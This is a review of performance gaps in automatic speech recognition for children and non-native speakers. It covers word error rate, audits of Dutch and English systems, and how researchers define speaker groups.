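# Fairness in speech recognition for children and non-native speakers: measuring performance gaps between groups

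## How speech recognition is scored and why unequal error matters

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software turns recorded speech into text. It is used for video captions, dictation and voice assistants. Most systems make more errors on children's speech than on adults' speech, and more on second-language speakers than on native speakers. Researchers measure these differences by running one system on recordings from several groups of speakers and comparing the number of errors in each group. In such an audit, nearly every step involves a choice that can enlarge or hide the difference.

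### From sound to text

A digital recording is a long list of numbers, often 16,000 for each second of sound. In the usual first step, described in *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), software slides a 25-millisecond window along the recording in 10-millisecond steps and computes how much energy each window holds at different frequencies. This gives a hundred snapshots per second. A neural network, the encoder, then turns the snapshots into a more abstract description of the sounds. The encoder learns what a *b* or a long *e* sounds like by training on many hours of recordings. Because patterns learned from adult voices fit adult voices best, problems for children can start in this training.

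The last component, the decoder, converts the description into words. A word in conversation lasts about a quarter of a second, or 25 snapshots. More than one string of words may fit the sound, and information about which words tend to follow others helps the decoder choose between them. For example, *milk* is more likely than *silk* after *she drank a glass of*. A language model is a component that stores this kind of information. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) sorts current systems by where they get it.

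Some systems have no language model. Their network outputs a letter or a blank for each snapshot of audio, and a simple rule merges the repeats and drops the blanks, a method called CTC. Encoder-decoder systems such as OpenAI's Whisper have a built-in language model because they predict each piece of text from both the audio and the text so far, and so learn the patterns of their training transcripts. The newest design feeds the encoded audio into a large language model that has already been trained on a great deal of written text.

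The newest design has not displaced the others. *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026) compares models after further training on a range of languages. The CTC models had the lowest median character error rate, 12.0% compared with 17.8% for the language-model decoders. However, the CTC models had also been trained on more languages beforehand, so the ranking does not isolate the effect of the decoder. The paper also covers a fourth design, the transducer, which adds a small language model to CTC and suits live transcription.

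The language model matters in an audit because it can override the audio as well as help interpret it. It may turn a learner's unusual word order or a child's invented word into something more conventional. Ginjala and colleagues tested a related concern, that large language models trained heavily on standard written English would widen performance gaps between ethnic groups, and found no widening on clean recordings.

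### Word error rate

Scoring starts from a human transcript of the recording, the reference transcript. Software lines up the system's output with it, word by word, in whatever way needs the fewest corrections. Three kinds of correction exist: a wrong word in place of the right one (substitution), a missing word (deletion) and an extra word (insertion). The word error rate, or WER, is their total divided by the length of the reference:

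WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S, D and I are the numbers of substitutions, deletions and insertions, and N is the number of words in the reference transcript. Suppose a child says *the girl left her red shoes under the old bed*, and the system returns *and the girl left her bread shoes under the bed*.

| | | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | – | the | girl | left | her | red | shoes | under | the | old | bed |
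| Output | and | the | girl | left | her | bread | shoes | under | the | – | bed |
| Error | I | | | | | S | | | | D | |

The reference has ten words, so WER is (1 + 1 + 1) / 10, or 30%. The system still got eight of the ten words right, which is 80% rather than 70%, because the inserted *and* counts as an error but doesn't replace or remove any word the child said.

WER can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors but don't add to the length of the reference. If a speaker says *yes please* and the output is *yes please thank you for watching*, the four extra words over a two-word reference give a WER of 200%. Output with no basis in the speech is called hallucination, and it affects some groups of speakers more than others. On 511 recordings of Indian-accented English, Ginjala and colleagues counted 495 inserted words from Whisper's large-v3 model, about half of all its errors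 there. The model transcribed one sentence about a man named Boyd as a repeating phrase about the first day of something. On American accents, it inserted fewer than one word per hundred. Its WER on the Indian-accented recordings was 19.0%, worse than the 17.6% of a Whisper model about a sixth of its size.

WER counts all word errors equally, so missing *of* raises it as much as missing *Tuesday*. Jurafsky and Martin report that researchers broadly agree this is a defect but have not found a replacement that works for every use. WER also depends heavily on the material. The English figures Jurafsky and Martin collected, from around 2023 and 2024, range from 1.4% for clearly read audiobooks to 5.8% for telephone calls between strangers and 25.5% for dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. For some languages with less training data, such as Bengali and Swahili, WER is 50% or more.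 A WER of 15% for a group of children is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the children were doing and how far away the microphone was.

### Three meanings of "bias"

In the speech literature, "bias" usually means a difference in error rates between groups of speakers, as in *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025). A plainer name for this is a performance gap.

Statisticians use "bias" differently, to mean the tendency of an estimate to come out too high or too low on average. An audit that recruits only confident young readers will tend to understate children's error rate, and recruiting more of the same readers will not fix this. Chance error in a small sample is a different problem because it can push the estimate either way. The two meanings of "bias" are easy to confuse because a formula for measuring bias between groups can itself be biased in the statistical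 sense.

Bias also has an everyday meaning, unfair treatment. Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, a survey of more than 400 studies, call this social bias and define it as systematic and unfair discrimination on the basis of socially salient characteristics such as race, accent or ability. A performance gap is often evidence of social bias, but neither guarantees the other. If an auditor recorded the adults in a studio and the children in a noisy classroom, some of the gap comes from the recording conditions. Social bias can also exist without a measured gap. Lin and colleagues point out that software for deciding when a speaker has finished relies on pause lengths typical of adult conversation. It cuts off people who pause longer, but an audit that uses pre-cut recordings will still give them a good WER.

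### How the study of gaps began

Reports of dialect problems in speech recognition go back at least to 1991, but current research mostly starts with work on YouTube captions. Tatman (2017), in *Gender and Dialect Bias in YouTube's Automatic Captions*, used videos from a craze in which people filmed themselves naming their home region and reading a fixed list of words. She checked the captions by hand for 80 native English speakers, eight men and eight women from each of five regions: California, Georgia, New England, New Zealand and Scotland. Captions were worse for Scottish speakers than for American or New Zealand speakers, and worse for women than for men.

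The task was hard. The words came in isolation, which deprives a language model of context, and the list's designers had chosen them because people pronounce them differently. Tatman also tested whether pitch explained the gender difference by shifting one woman's recording up and down, but the captions contained only 9 errors in 434 words across all versions, too few to show any effect.

A second 2017 study, Tatman and Kasten's *Effects of Talker Dialect, Gender & Race on Accuracy of Bing Speech*, found reliable differences by dialect and race in the accuracy of YouTube's captions. Error rates for Microsoft's Bing Speech also differed between groups, but not by enough to rule out chance. The second study did not replicate the first study's gender result, a conflict noted in Ngueajio and Washington's 2022 review, *Hey ASR System! Why Aren't You More Inclusive?*

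The subject's best-known number comes from *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020), which tested commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews. The study matched 2,141 snippets from 73 Black speakers with 2,141 from 42 White speakers, so that the two sets were similar in age, gender and snippet length. Averaged over the five systems, WER was 35% for the Black speakers and 19% for the White speakers. Microsoft's system was the most accurate, with 27% against 15%, and Apple's the least, with 45% against 23%. These averages arguably understate the gap. If a transcript with a WER above 50% is unusable, then 23% of the Black speakers' snippets produced unusable transcripts, compared with 1.6% of the White speakers'.

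Koenecke and colleagues also tested whether word choice or sound was responsible for the gap. They compared error rates on identical short phrases, such as "and my mother was a", spoken by Black and White speakers of the same gender and similar age. The error rates still differed by about a factor of two, so the difference had to lie in pronunciation, rhythm or something else about the audio.

The design's weak point is that the Black speakers lived in the eastern United States and the White speakers in California. However, errors rose with the number of African American English features in a snippet, which suggests that region alone does not explain the gap. In Rochester, New York, where the Black speakers used few of these features, the median error rate was 20%, close to the 18% and 15% at the two Californian sites.

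Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, kept region constant by drawing all their speakers from the Pacific Northwest. They tested four commercial systems in 2022 and found a mean WER of 20% for African American speakers and 15% for White speakers, though IBM's system scored 21% for both. Each group had only four people, who read single words inside a fixed phrase, so the study is better evidence for the direction of the gap than for its size.

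The gap has persisted through several generations of technology. Ginjala and colleagues tested nine openly available models on recordings of Americans who all read from the same set of prompts, and Black speakers had the highest WER in every one. Their WER fell from 41.6% with the oldest design to 8.5% with the most accurate model, but that model's WER for White speakers was 2.8%. With Whisper large-v3, however, the difference between Black and White speakers was small enough to be due to chance.

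*Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) credits Siyuan Feng and colleagues with extending Koenecke's group-by-group comparison to age, regional accent and non-native speech in 2021. It also cites later work in which the gap for children persisted across Whisper model sizes.

### Where children and non-native speakers meet these systems

Speech recognition errors matter especially for children who are learning to read. *KIRA* (2026) describes a screening system for the first years of school in which a child reads words and short passages aloud and the teacher receives a report. The system's developers trained its models further on children's speech because models built mainly on adult speech were not accurate enough for screening. If a child reads *red* correctly and the software outputs *bread*, the report shows a reading mistake that the child never made. A language model can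 also replace a misread word with the expected one, so that a real mistake does not appear in the report.

*Building an ASR Solution for Training and Assessing Children's Reading* (2026) describes an app for reading in Bambara, a language of Mali. Evaluators tried the app in classrooms in Bamako and judged it fit for continued use in nine of ten trials, though eight of those nine showed minor faults that needed correcting. Children under ten accounted for most of the remaining errors, though the test included only 93 of their utterances, compared with 527 from older children.

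Non-native speakers encounter ASR in the same voice assistants and dictation programs as everyone else, and in language-learning software, where the feedback they get depends on the words the system recognizes. Some also encounter it in scored job interviews and language tests.

Recognition errors also matter in clinics, where a wrong word may cause physical harm. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that medical dictation software makes more errors on accented speech, and that dictation errors include wrong drug names and doses. The review *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* reports a home healthcare study in which an Amazon service transcribed patients' speech with a median WER of 50% for Black patients and 33% for White patients, and even the lower rate looks poor for a medical record.

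### What users say the errors cost them

Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, asked users in four parts of the United States what they do after a speech recognition error, which error rates do not measure. They collected answers by interview or online questionnaire between July 2023 and August 2025. They recruited 494 people and analysed the answers of the 215 who fitted the target backgrounds and had nearly completed the survey. Most participants in Atlanta (86 people) were African American. The Gulf Coast group (61) included African American and French Creole speakers, the Miami Beach group (43) was largely Caribbean, Hispanic and Black, and the Tucson group (25) was mainly Native American. All described themselves as speakers of an underrepresented dialect and regular users of voice technology.

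When a system failed, 83% of participants repeated themselves. At the three sites that offered a more detailed list of options, 73% spoke louder, 71% slowed down and 69% did the task by hand. Just over half of all participants reported feeling excluded on cultural, ethnic or racial grounds. Many blamed themselves even though they knew the technology was at fault. "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language," one person in Atlanta wrote. About three quarters were still willing to give voice samples to improve the systems.

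Half the participants, and 80% of those in Tucson, also ticked "stop using technology" as a way of coping. Liang and Wassink interpret this as complete abandonment, but the participants were regular users, and some may have meant only that they gave up on the device at that moment. The survey also had no comparison group of mainstream-dialect speakers, who presumably repeat themselves to their phones too, so we can't tell from the percentages how much of the effort comes from dialect. The personal accounts are stronger evidence, and they agree with earlier ones. *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021) found that errors left African American users feeling "othered".

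Some of Liang and Wassink's participants had a first language other than English, such as Navajo, but the study did not recruit them as non-native speakers. The evidence on second-language users comes from smaller studies. Ngueajio and Washington summarise one in which 16 native and 16 non-native speakers of English each carried out 12 everyday tasks with Google Assistant. The non-native speakers said that it kept misunderstanding and interrupting them, and they preferred using it on a phone, where the screen gave them visual feedback. They were all Mandarin speakers living in English-speaking countries, so people with less exposure to English might well fare worse. In *StepWrite* (2025), a study of dictation tools, several non-native speakers gave up on Microsoft Word's voice commands after repeated misfires, even though they had a printed list of the commands.

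There is even less evidence about children. Liang and Wassink's youngest participants were 18, and in the Bamako classrooms, adult evaluators recorded how the children got on with the app.

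## How large the gaps are for children and non-native speakers

Since 2021, researchers have tested a series of speech recognizers on the same set of Dutch recordings, so the Dutch results show most clearly how the gaps have changed. The English figures are newer and include younger children, but each study uses different recordings.

### The first Dutch audit

In *Quantifying Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Feng, Kudina and colleagues (2021) trained a system on 483 hours of speech from adults in the Netherlands. The system was a hybrid, an older design that combines a network for recognizing sounds with a separate language model. They tested it on JASMIN, a collection of recordings of children, teenagers, older adults and non-native speakers, groups missing from the training data. Most speakers read aloud and talked to a machine.

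On read speech, word error rate (WER) was 18.4% for native teenagers, 24.2% for native adults over 65 and 35.3% for native children aged 7 to 11. It was 55.1% for non-native children and 56.9% for non-native adults. WER was higher for every group when speakers talked to a machine, ranging from 35.3% for native teenagers to 61.6% for non-native children.

On a standard test of news broadcasts, the same system had a WER of 5.5%. Those recordings differ from the children's in much more than the speakers' ages, so the gap between 5.5% and the children's 35.3% cannot be attributed to age alone. On adults' telephone calls, for instance, the system's WER was 20.8%, higher than on the teenagers' reading. JASMIN has no native adults under 65, so the native teenagers are the best available comparison. Compared with theirs, the WER on read speech was about 17 percentage points higher for native children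 and 38.5 points higher for non-native adults.

Some native speakers also had high error rates. All the training speech came from the Netherlands, and teenagers from Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, had a WER of 40.5% on read speech. That was more than twice the rate for Dutch teenagers, and higher than the rate for Dutch children.

Feng, Halpern and colleagues (2023), in *Towards inclusive automatic speech recognition*, repeated the audit with a different hybrid system and an encoder-decoder system, using the same collection of training speech. With the new hybrid, errors on read speech were about a quarter lower in every group, but the groups ranked in the same order. WER was 11.8 points higher for native children than for native teenagers, and 23.1 points higher for non-native speakers than for native speakers. With 300 speakers in the comparison, both differences were far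 too large to be explained by chance.

Choosing a system by its headline score can mislead, as a side comparison in the same article shows. The network design from 2021 was slightly better than its replacement on news broadcasts, with a WER of 5.6% compared with 6.3%, but much worse on JASMIN's read speech. For native speakers, its WER was 30.0%, compared with 19.6% for the replacement. For non-native speakers, it was 59.5%, compared with 42.7%.

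### Newer systems on the same recordings

In *Uncovering Bias in ASR Systems*, Fuckner, Horsman and colleagues (2023) ran two newer models on JASMIN. One was Meta's wav2vec2, which first learns from recordings without transcripts. Their version was further trained on Dutch, including the adult speech that Feng's group had used. The other was Whisper large-v2, used as OpenAI released it. The table gives each group's WER in percent, first on read speech and then on human-machine speech.

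| Speakers | Hybrid, 2021 | Hybrid, 2023 | wav2vec2, 2023 | Whisper large-v2, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native teenagers (12–16) | 18.4 / 35.3 | 14.0 / 22.8 | 10.9 / 17.8 | 8.0 / 13.3 |
| Native older adults (65+) | 24.2 / 39.5 | 18.6 / 30.6 | 10.9 / 25.2 | 8.7 / 19.6 |
| Native children (7–11) | 35.3 / 43.4 | 25.8 / 30.0 | 17.4 / 24.1 | 13.9 / 16.9 |
| Non-native children (7–16) | 55.1 / 61.6 | 42.0 / 42.5 | 28.0 / 38.8 | 18.8 / 25.0 |
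| Non-native adults (18–60) | 56.9 / 61.3 | 43.6 / 43.7 | 28.1 / 39.3 | 18.8 / 32.1 |

The columns are not perfectly comparable, because the native groups for wav2vec2 and Whisper include Flemish speakers and those for the hybrids do not. Even so, errors on read speech fell by more than half in every group between the 2021 hybrid and Whisper, and the gap between non-native adults and native teenagers shrank from 38.5 points to 10.8. The relative gaps shrank less. Non-native adults had 3.1 times the teenagers' error rate with the 2021 hybrid and 2.4 times with Whisper, while the ratio for native children only fell from 1.9 to 1.7.

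By contrast, the Flemish gap on read speech nearly closed with Whisper. Flemish speakers of every age had error rates within the range of the Dutch regions, likely because Whisper's training data included more varieties of Dutch, though OpenAI has not published that data. Whisper also hallucinated here, getting stuck repeating words, which brought its WER on read speech close to 100% for a few speakers. Fuckner and colleagues found no pattern in when this happened, but it stopped when they kept the model from using its own earlier output as context.

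More recent work confirms that error rates for children remain high unless developers adapt a model to children's speech. *Transcribing Children's Speech* (Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on sentences and words read by native Dutch children aged 7 to 11 from JASMIN. Without extra training on children's speech, WER was 16.9% for Whisper large-v2, 17.9% for NVIDIA's 2025 Parakeet model and 23.6% for a Dutch version of wav2vec2. A prompt that encouraged Whisper to transcribe exactly what the child said lowered its WER to 15.7%.

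The other five models had extra training on about eight hours of children's speech, and their WER ranged from 5.5% to 12.2%. WER would probably be higher for children new to the models, because Lathouwers and colleagues split the data by recording rather than by speaker, so the same child's voice could be in both the training and test sets. Even the best model made at least one error in 27% of the recordings. The study had no adult group, so it doesn't measure the gap between children and adults.

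It also shows how much "children's speech" can vary. The same nine models had WERs between 70% and 111% on recordings from a Dutch reading tutor called DART. Without extra training, Whisper large-v2 had a WER of 16.9% on JASMIN and 77.6% on DART, a far bigger difference than any between two groups in the table above. The children in the DART recordings were third-graders still learning to read, and they mostly read isolated words. The recordings also had background noise and were made with microphones of varying quality.

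*Speech recognition performance disparities between Dutch diverse speaker groups* (Zhang, De Valck and Scharenborg, 2026) is the broadest recent test of Dutch and includes commercial products. The team compared nine systems from Google, Microsoft, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI, mostly in the versions available in mid-2025, with three it had trained itself. All twelve made significantly more errors on non-native speakers of Dutch in the Netherlands than on native speakers. The largest non-native gap for any system was 41.4 points, compared with 16.1 for age and 11.7 for gender. These are worst cases, not typical results, but they show that a gap of the size Feng's group found in 2021 can still occur.

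Zhang and colleagues also found that updates to the companies' systems did not always reduce errors for these groups or narrow the gaps. A Radboud University thesis, *Off-the-shelf benchmarking of Dutch ASR systems for use in child health clinics* (2025), compared nine models, including Amazon's transcription service, and found that all of them did worse on children and non-native speakers.

### Where the Dutch pattern breaks down

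Among native speakers, children have the most errors on read speech, but in human-machine speech the table shows the three newer systems doing as well on children as on older adults, or slightly better. In Zhang and colleagues' data for the Netherlands, nine of the twelve systems showed no significant difference between the two groups in human-machine speech, and one of Google's systems did significantly better on children. Reading aloud may contribute to children's errors. When Feng and colleagues listened to some of the children's recordings for the 2023 article, they noticed hesitations and very loud speech in the read passages.

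The extra errors associated with being a child and with being a non-native speaker don't simply add up either. In the Netherlands, systems had similar error rates for non-native children and non-native adults on read speech, even though they did much worse on native children than on native teenagers. One reason may be that the non-native children's group includes many teenagers, up to age 16. In Flanders, however, most of the systems that Zhang and colleagues tested did better on non-native adults' reading than on non-native children's.

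The Flemish recordings also show how much the non-native gap can depend on who is in the sample. Error rates for non-native speakers were roughly 6 to 15 percentage points lower in Flanders than in the Netherlands, although the two groups were similarly proficient. Zhang and colleagues suggest that differences in the speakers, the length of their sentences or their topics could explain this. The non-native gap in one collection is therefore a poor predictor of the gap in another, even in the same language.

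Systems generally make more errors when people talk than when they read, but the effect of speaking style on the gaps between groups is unclear. With the 2023 hybrid, native speakers' WER was about ten points higher when they talked, while non-native speakers' barely changed, so the gap shrank from 23.1 points on read speech to 13.9. Feng and colleagues suggest that native speakers articulate less carefully when they talk than when they read, while non-native speakers change less. In Fuckner and colleagues' results, however, the gap grew from 8.7 points on read speech to 11.4 on human-machine speech with Whisper, and from 14.9 to 16.6 with wav2vec2.

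*Automatic Speech Recognition of Non-Native Child Speech for Language Learning Applications* (Bai, Tejedor-García et al., 2023) found a large gap between native and non-native speakers in read speech and a much smaller one in dialogue, using JASMIN recordings of 41 native and 53 non-native speakers aged 11 to 18. Whisper's word error rate on read speech was 8.0% for native speakers and 24.8% for non-native speakers. In dialogue, the rates were 30.7% and 33.8% for Whisper, and 44.8% and 44.6% for wav2vec2.

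I would not read this as evidence that conversation puts the two groups on an equal footing.

 

Fuckner and colleagues used the same wav2vec2 model and collection as Bai and colleagues, but their error rate for native teenagers talking to a machine was 17.8%, less than half as high. The two studies' speakers only partly overlap, but much of the difference probably comes from how each team prepared and scored the recordings. If preparation or scoring added errors to both groups' dialogue, it could have hidden a real gap.

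### English-speaking children, by age

JASMIN's youngest speakers are seven, and error rates are much higher for younger children. *Speech Recognition for Early Learning*, from the data science competition company DrivenData, includes a benchmark from June 2025. In it, leading systems had a WER of 6 to 7% on adult speech and 40 to 76% on speech from children under six.

The two ranges come from different tests. The adult figures are from a public leaderboard of leading systems. The children's figures come from running Whisper, and a version of Whisper with extra training on children's speech, on three collections of preschoolers' recordings. The difference between the ranges therefore reflects the choice of system and recordings as well as age. The benchmark also lists professional human transcribers at 8 to 10%, but that range comes from the 2022 paper that introduced Whisper and does not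 measure how well people would transcribe these preschoolers.

Figures from 2026 cover narrower age groups. DrivenData's own model for children's speech, pasketti-word, had a WER of 31% at ages 3 to 4, 11% at 5 to 7, 10% at 8 to 11 and 5% from 12 up. It made fewer errors than both Whisper models in every age group, but its error rate at ages 3 to 4 was still about three times its rate at ages 5 to 7. An audit that reports one figure for "children" would miss most of this variation. The figures do not isolate the effect of age, because recording settings and methods may also differ between age groups, and the group aged 12 and over includes difficult recordings of individual speech sounds.

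A companion model transcribes speech sounds instead of words. Its phoneme error rate, calculated like WER but on sounds, was 36% at ages 3 to 4, 32% at 5 to 7, 21% at 8 to 11 and 16% from 12 up. The largest drop comes after age seven, when word errors hardly change. One possible explanation is that the word model can use context to identify the right word even when a six-year-old mispronounces it.

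*Emilia2* (2026) provides a rough adult baseline. It tested Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, the general-purpose model on which DrivenData built pasketti-word, and reported a WER of 2.35% on clearly read English audiobooks. Even apart from the speakers' age, preschoolers' talk is a much harder task than an audiobook, so age could explain at most the difference between 2.35% and 31%.

Among school-age children, error rates can vary as much between systems as between groups. *KIRA* compared seven models on 3,027 recordings from MyST, a collection of English-speaking schoolchildren talking to a virtual science tutor. Without extra training on children's speech, the models' WER ranged from 13.9% for a Parakeet model to 38.1% for Whisper large-v3. Yet Whisper was the most accurate system in the Dutch table, so a good result on one group of children is weak evidence of how a model will rank on another.

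### Non-native English, by first language

A single figure for non-native speakers doesn't show how results differ by first language. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Roll and Graham that tested ten recent systems from NVIDIA, Microsoft and OpenAI on English. All ten showed large differences between native and non-native speakers, and the size of the gap depended on the speaker's first language.

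One of the most detailed recent breakdowns seems to contradict this. Ginjala and colleagues calculated error rates for 21 first languages in Fair-Speech, the recordings of Americans they also used to compare ethnic groups. With Whisper large-v3, native English speakers had a WER of 8.2%, compared with 3.8% for native Mandarin speakers. Native English speakers had the highest error rate with this model and most of the others.

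Ginjala and colleagues attribute much of the reversal to ethnicity. Black and Native American speakers make up a disproportionate share of the native English speakers in Fair-Speech, and the systems make more errors on their speech. The Mandarin speakers may also have been unusually proficient, since they were living in the United States. The result is a good reason to check who the native speakers are before using them as a baseline. But the samples were small, since a language needed only 50 recordings to qualify, and that many can come from a handful of people.

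*Linguistic Distance Segregates Latent Representations in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) points to the same peculiarity. It compares the WER of Whisper and two NVIDIA models with linguistic distance, a measure of how different a speaker's first language is from English. If distance were all that mattered, speakers of languages close to English should have a low WER. The cases with a short distance but a high WER came mainly from Fair-Speech.

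Other recent figures combine speakers of all first languages. *Unlocking Large Audio-Language Models for Interactive Language Learning* (2026) tested five models on L2-ARCTIC, a collection of English sentences read by non-native speakers. WER was 6.4% for the large Whisper model, 10.5% for the small one and 16.4% for the smaller of two wav2vec2 models. There was no native group for comparison. The 6.4% figure is low for non-native speech, probably partly because the speakers were carefully reading prepared sentences.

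In the same study, however, the wav2vec2 model with the highest WER was the most useful for detecting learners' mispronunciations, because the more accurate models tended to correct the speaker's mistakes.

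## Defining the groups

Every gap in the previous section depends on how researchers grouped the speakers. They define both "child" and "non-native" in several ways, and the choice of definition can nearly double a gap.

### Who counts as non-native

Whether a speaker counts as native can depend on the definition used. One example is a woman who spoke Marathi at home in Pune, went to an English-language school from the age of four and now works in Chicago. She is a non-native speaker of English if classified by first language, but close to a native speaker if classified by the age at which she learned it. She has probably never taken a test that grades proficiency. Her American colleagues hear an accent, though people from Pune may not. An auditor who sorts by country would group her with all other Indians, including those who grew up speaking English at home. If asked, she might call herself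 a native speaker of Indian English.

| Grouping | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| First language | Sounds and grammar that people carry over from one language to another | How long and how well someone has spoken the second language |
| Age of learning | Early learners' tendency to sound like the people around them | How much they have used the language since |
| Proficiency grade | Overall command of the language | Pronunciation in particular, and people who never took a test |
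| Accent as heard by listeners | Pronunciation itself | Grammar and word choice, and differences between listeners |
| Country | Features that people in a region share | Differences within the country, and migration |
| Self-description | Identity, and details that no fixed list anticipates | Consistency, since people describe the same accent in different words |

In *Speaking of accent*, Prinos, Patwari and Power (2024) analysed how 22 papers from 2022 on speech technology and accent or dialect grouped speakers. Ten papers grouped them by region or nationality, eight into native and non-native, four by first language and two by race. Some used more than one grouping, two used none, and no paper defined "accent". The sample came from IEEE and ACM publications, which don't include Interspeech, a major speech conference, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field.

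*Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (Papakyriakopoulos, Bourke and colleagues, 2023) defines an accent as a way of pronouncing a language, a dialect as a way of speaking that can also differ in grammar and vocabulary, and "variety" as a neutral word for either. The distinction matters in an audit because unfamiliar grammar and vocabulary make a recognizer's language model less reliable, as Aksënova, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Accented Speech Recognition*. Two people with equally strong accents can therefore have quite different error rates if only one of them uses grammar and vocabulary unfamiliar to the model.

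Ratings of accent also depend on the listener. In one of the 22 papers, thirteen native speakers of American English rated recordings on a scale from "no accent" to "very strong accent". Listeners in Mumbai or Glasgow would presumably have rated the same recordings differently. None of the other 21 papers described the accent of anyone who labelled speech.

A speaker's country is easier to record, but it only roughly indicates how they speak. *Global Performance Disparities Between English-Language Accents in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2022) covers more than 2,700 English speakers born in 171 countries, an average of about 16 per country, and controls statistically for several linguistic factors. Aksënova and colleagues note that background noise and recording quality can also vary by region, so some of a country's gap may come from its recordings even with these controls.

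Letting speakers describe themselves avoids imposing categories on them, but it doesn't produce ready-made groups. Reid and Williams (2023), in *Common Voice and accent choice*, found that contributors to Common Voice, Mozilla's public collection of volunteers' recordings, described their own accents in diverse ways. An auditor would have to merge those descriptions into groups, and would therefore still be imposing categories on the speakers.

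### Indian and Nigerian English

English is an official language in India and Nigeria. Many people there learn it in early childhood and speak it with each other every day, and their English has regular patterns of its own, just as Scottish English does. Neal Patwari, who co-wrote *Speaking of accent*, grew up in the United States in a family from India. He says that listening to Indian English taught him that it follows rules and is not a faulty version of another variety.

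An auditor who groups speakers by first language will count most speakers of Indian English as non-native. In *Mitigating Accent-Language Confusion in Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Language Identification*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) apply this label to the speakers in Svarah, a collection of Indian-accented English. The label is correct by their definition, since they selected speakers whose first languages were Hindi, Tamil, Nepali and so on. But it puts people who may have used English all their lives in the same category as recent learners.

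Another cause is that researchers rarely say which accent they treat as normal. Prinos and colleagues found that 20 of the 22 papers assumed a standard accent but only three named it, and six described some speakers as having no accent. If a paper uses "English" to mean American English without saying so, Indian English can only appear as a departure from it. Prinos and colleagues advise naming every accent in a study, including the default. Some researchers already treat these Englishes as varieties in their own right. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Weilinghoff that compared Whisper's results on Nigerian and Scottish English.

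Linguists object more broadly to the term "native speaker". Cheng, Burgess and colleagues (2021), in *The Problematic Concept of Native Speaker in Psycholinguistics*, argue that it mixes up several things: when, in what order and in what setting someone learned a language, and their social or cultural identity. A Nigerian who learned Yoruba from birth and English from the age of three might count as a native speaker of English by age and identity but not by order. Heritage speakers, who grow up with one language at home and another outside it, are also hard to classify. Tsehaye, Pashkova and colleagues (2021), in *Deconstructing the Native Speaker*, compare them with people who grew up with a single language and conclude that the native speaker category is flawed because it does not reflect the diversity of the people in it.

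Cheng and colleagues want researchers to drop the term "native speaker" and state the characteristic they mean. In a Dutch audit, that could be "first language other than Dutch, started learning Dutch after the age of 12". This is more informative, but comparing results with older studies still requires the native/non-native split, because most of those studies report it.

The distinction between learners and speakers of an established variety of English also affects how to interpret a performance gap. If a beginner uses a wrong word and the recognizer replaces it with the right one, the transcript is inaccurate, but the beginner did make a mistake. If the recognizer "corrects" a phrase that is standard in Lagos, only the recognizer has made a mistake. An audit that pools the two groups can't separate these cases.

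### Testing the proficiency grade

The 2021 Dutch audit by Feng and colleagues did not find that more proficient non-native adults were easier to recognize. They split these speakers by CEFR level, a European proficiency scale that runs from A1 for beginners to C2. The table gives the WER on read speech, with the number of speakers in brackets.

| Level | Women | Men | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 58.4% (4) | 56.4% (6) | 57.2% (10) |
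| A2 | 58.3% (18) | 51.4% (7) | 56.5% (25) |
| B1 | 53.3% (6) | 64.4% (3) | 57.0% (9) |

The overall rates are nearly identical, but the B1 figure depends heavily on three men. If their error rate had matched the A2 men's 51.4%, the B1 average would have been about 52.7%, and the audit would have shown a modest benefit from proficiency. Women's error rates fell between A1 and B1, by about 5 points on read speech and 6 points when they talked to a machine, but with only four women at A1 and six at B1, that could easily be chance too. The samples are too small to confirm or rule out an effect of several points.

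The range of levels was also narrow. JASMIN's makers deliberately recruited learners at the lower levels, where they saw the most need for language-learning software, and only one adult in this group was above B1. Comparing A1 with B1 is a much weaker test than comparing A1 with C1. A CEFR grade also covers grammar, vocabulary and comprehension, which matter less when someone reads a prepared text aloud. A learner can understand Dutch well and still have a strong accent. First languages also varied within each level, and when a system gets more than half the words wrong, small improvements in pronunciation may not change its error rate.

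Zhang and colleagues conclude that differences in language proficiency affect most systems more than demographic or regional differences do. This is consistent with the table because they count the contrast between native and non-native speakers as a difference in proficiency. JASMIN has no proficiency grades for non-native children, so nobody can repeat the test on those children.

### Age bands

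Two studies give different age ranges for the native children and teenagers in JASMIN. Feng and colleagues give 7 to 11 and 12 to 16, while *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* gives 6 to 13 and 12 to 18. The studies almost certainly describe the same people, because both have 71 Dutch children and 63 Dutch teenagers, and their other groups also match in size. JASMIN's makers planned to recruit speakers in the narrower ranges, and the wider ranges are probably the speakers' actual ages. The wider ranges overlap at 12 and 13, which makes sense if the makers sorted pupils by primary and secondary school.

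A reader who took the labels literally could think the two studies tested different children. The confusion probably does little harm for native speakers of this age, since few 12-year-olds differ much from 11-year-olds, but a one-year difference matters far more among younger children.

A five-year-old is still learning to produce some sounds and has a much shorter vocal tract than an adult, which changes the frequencies in the child's speech. Young children also speak more slowly and less consistently. By fifteen, most of this development is over, although some boys' voices are still deepening. DrivenData's results for English-speaking children show the effect. Word error rate fell by about 8 percentage points per year of age between the 3-to-4 and 5-to-7 age bands, but by only about 0.3 points per year between the 5-to-7 and 8-to-11 bands, measured from midpoint to midpoint.

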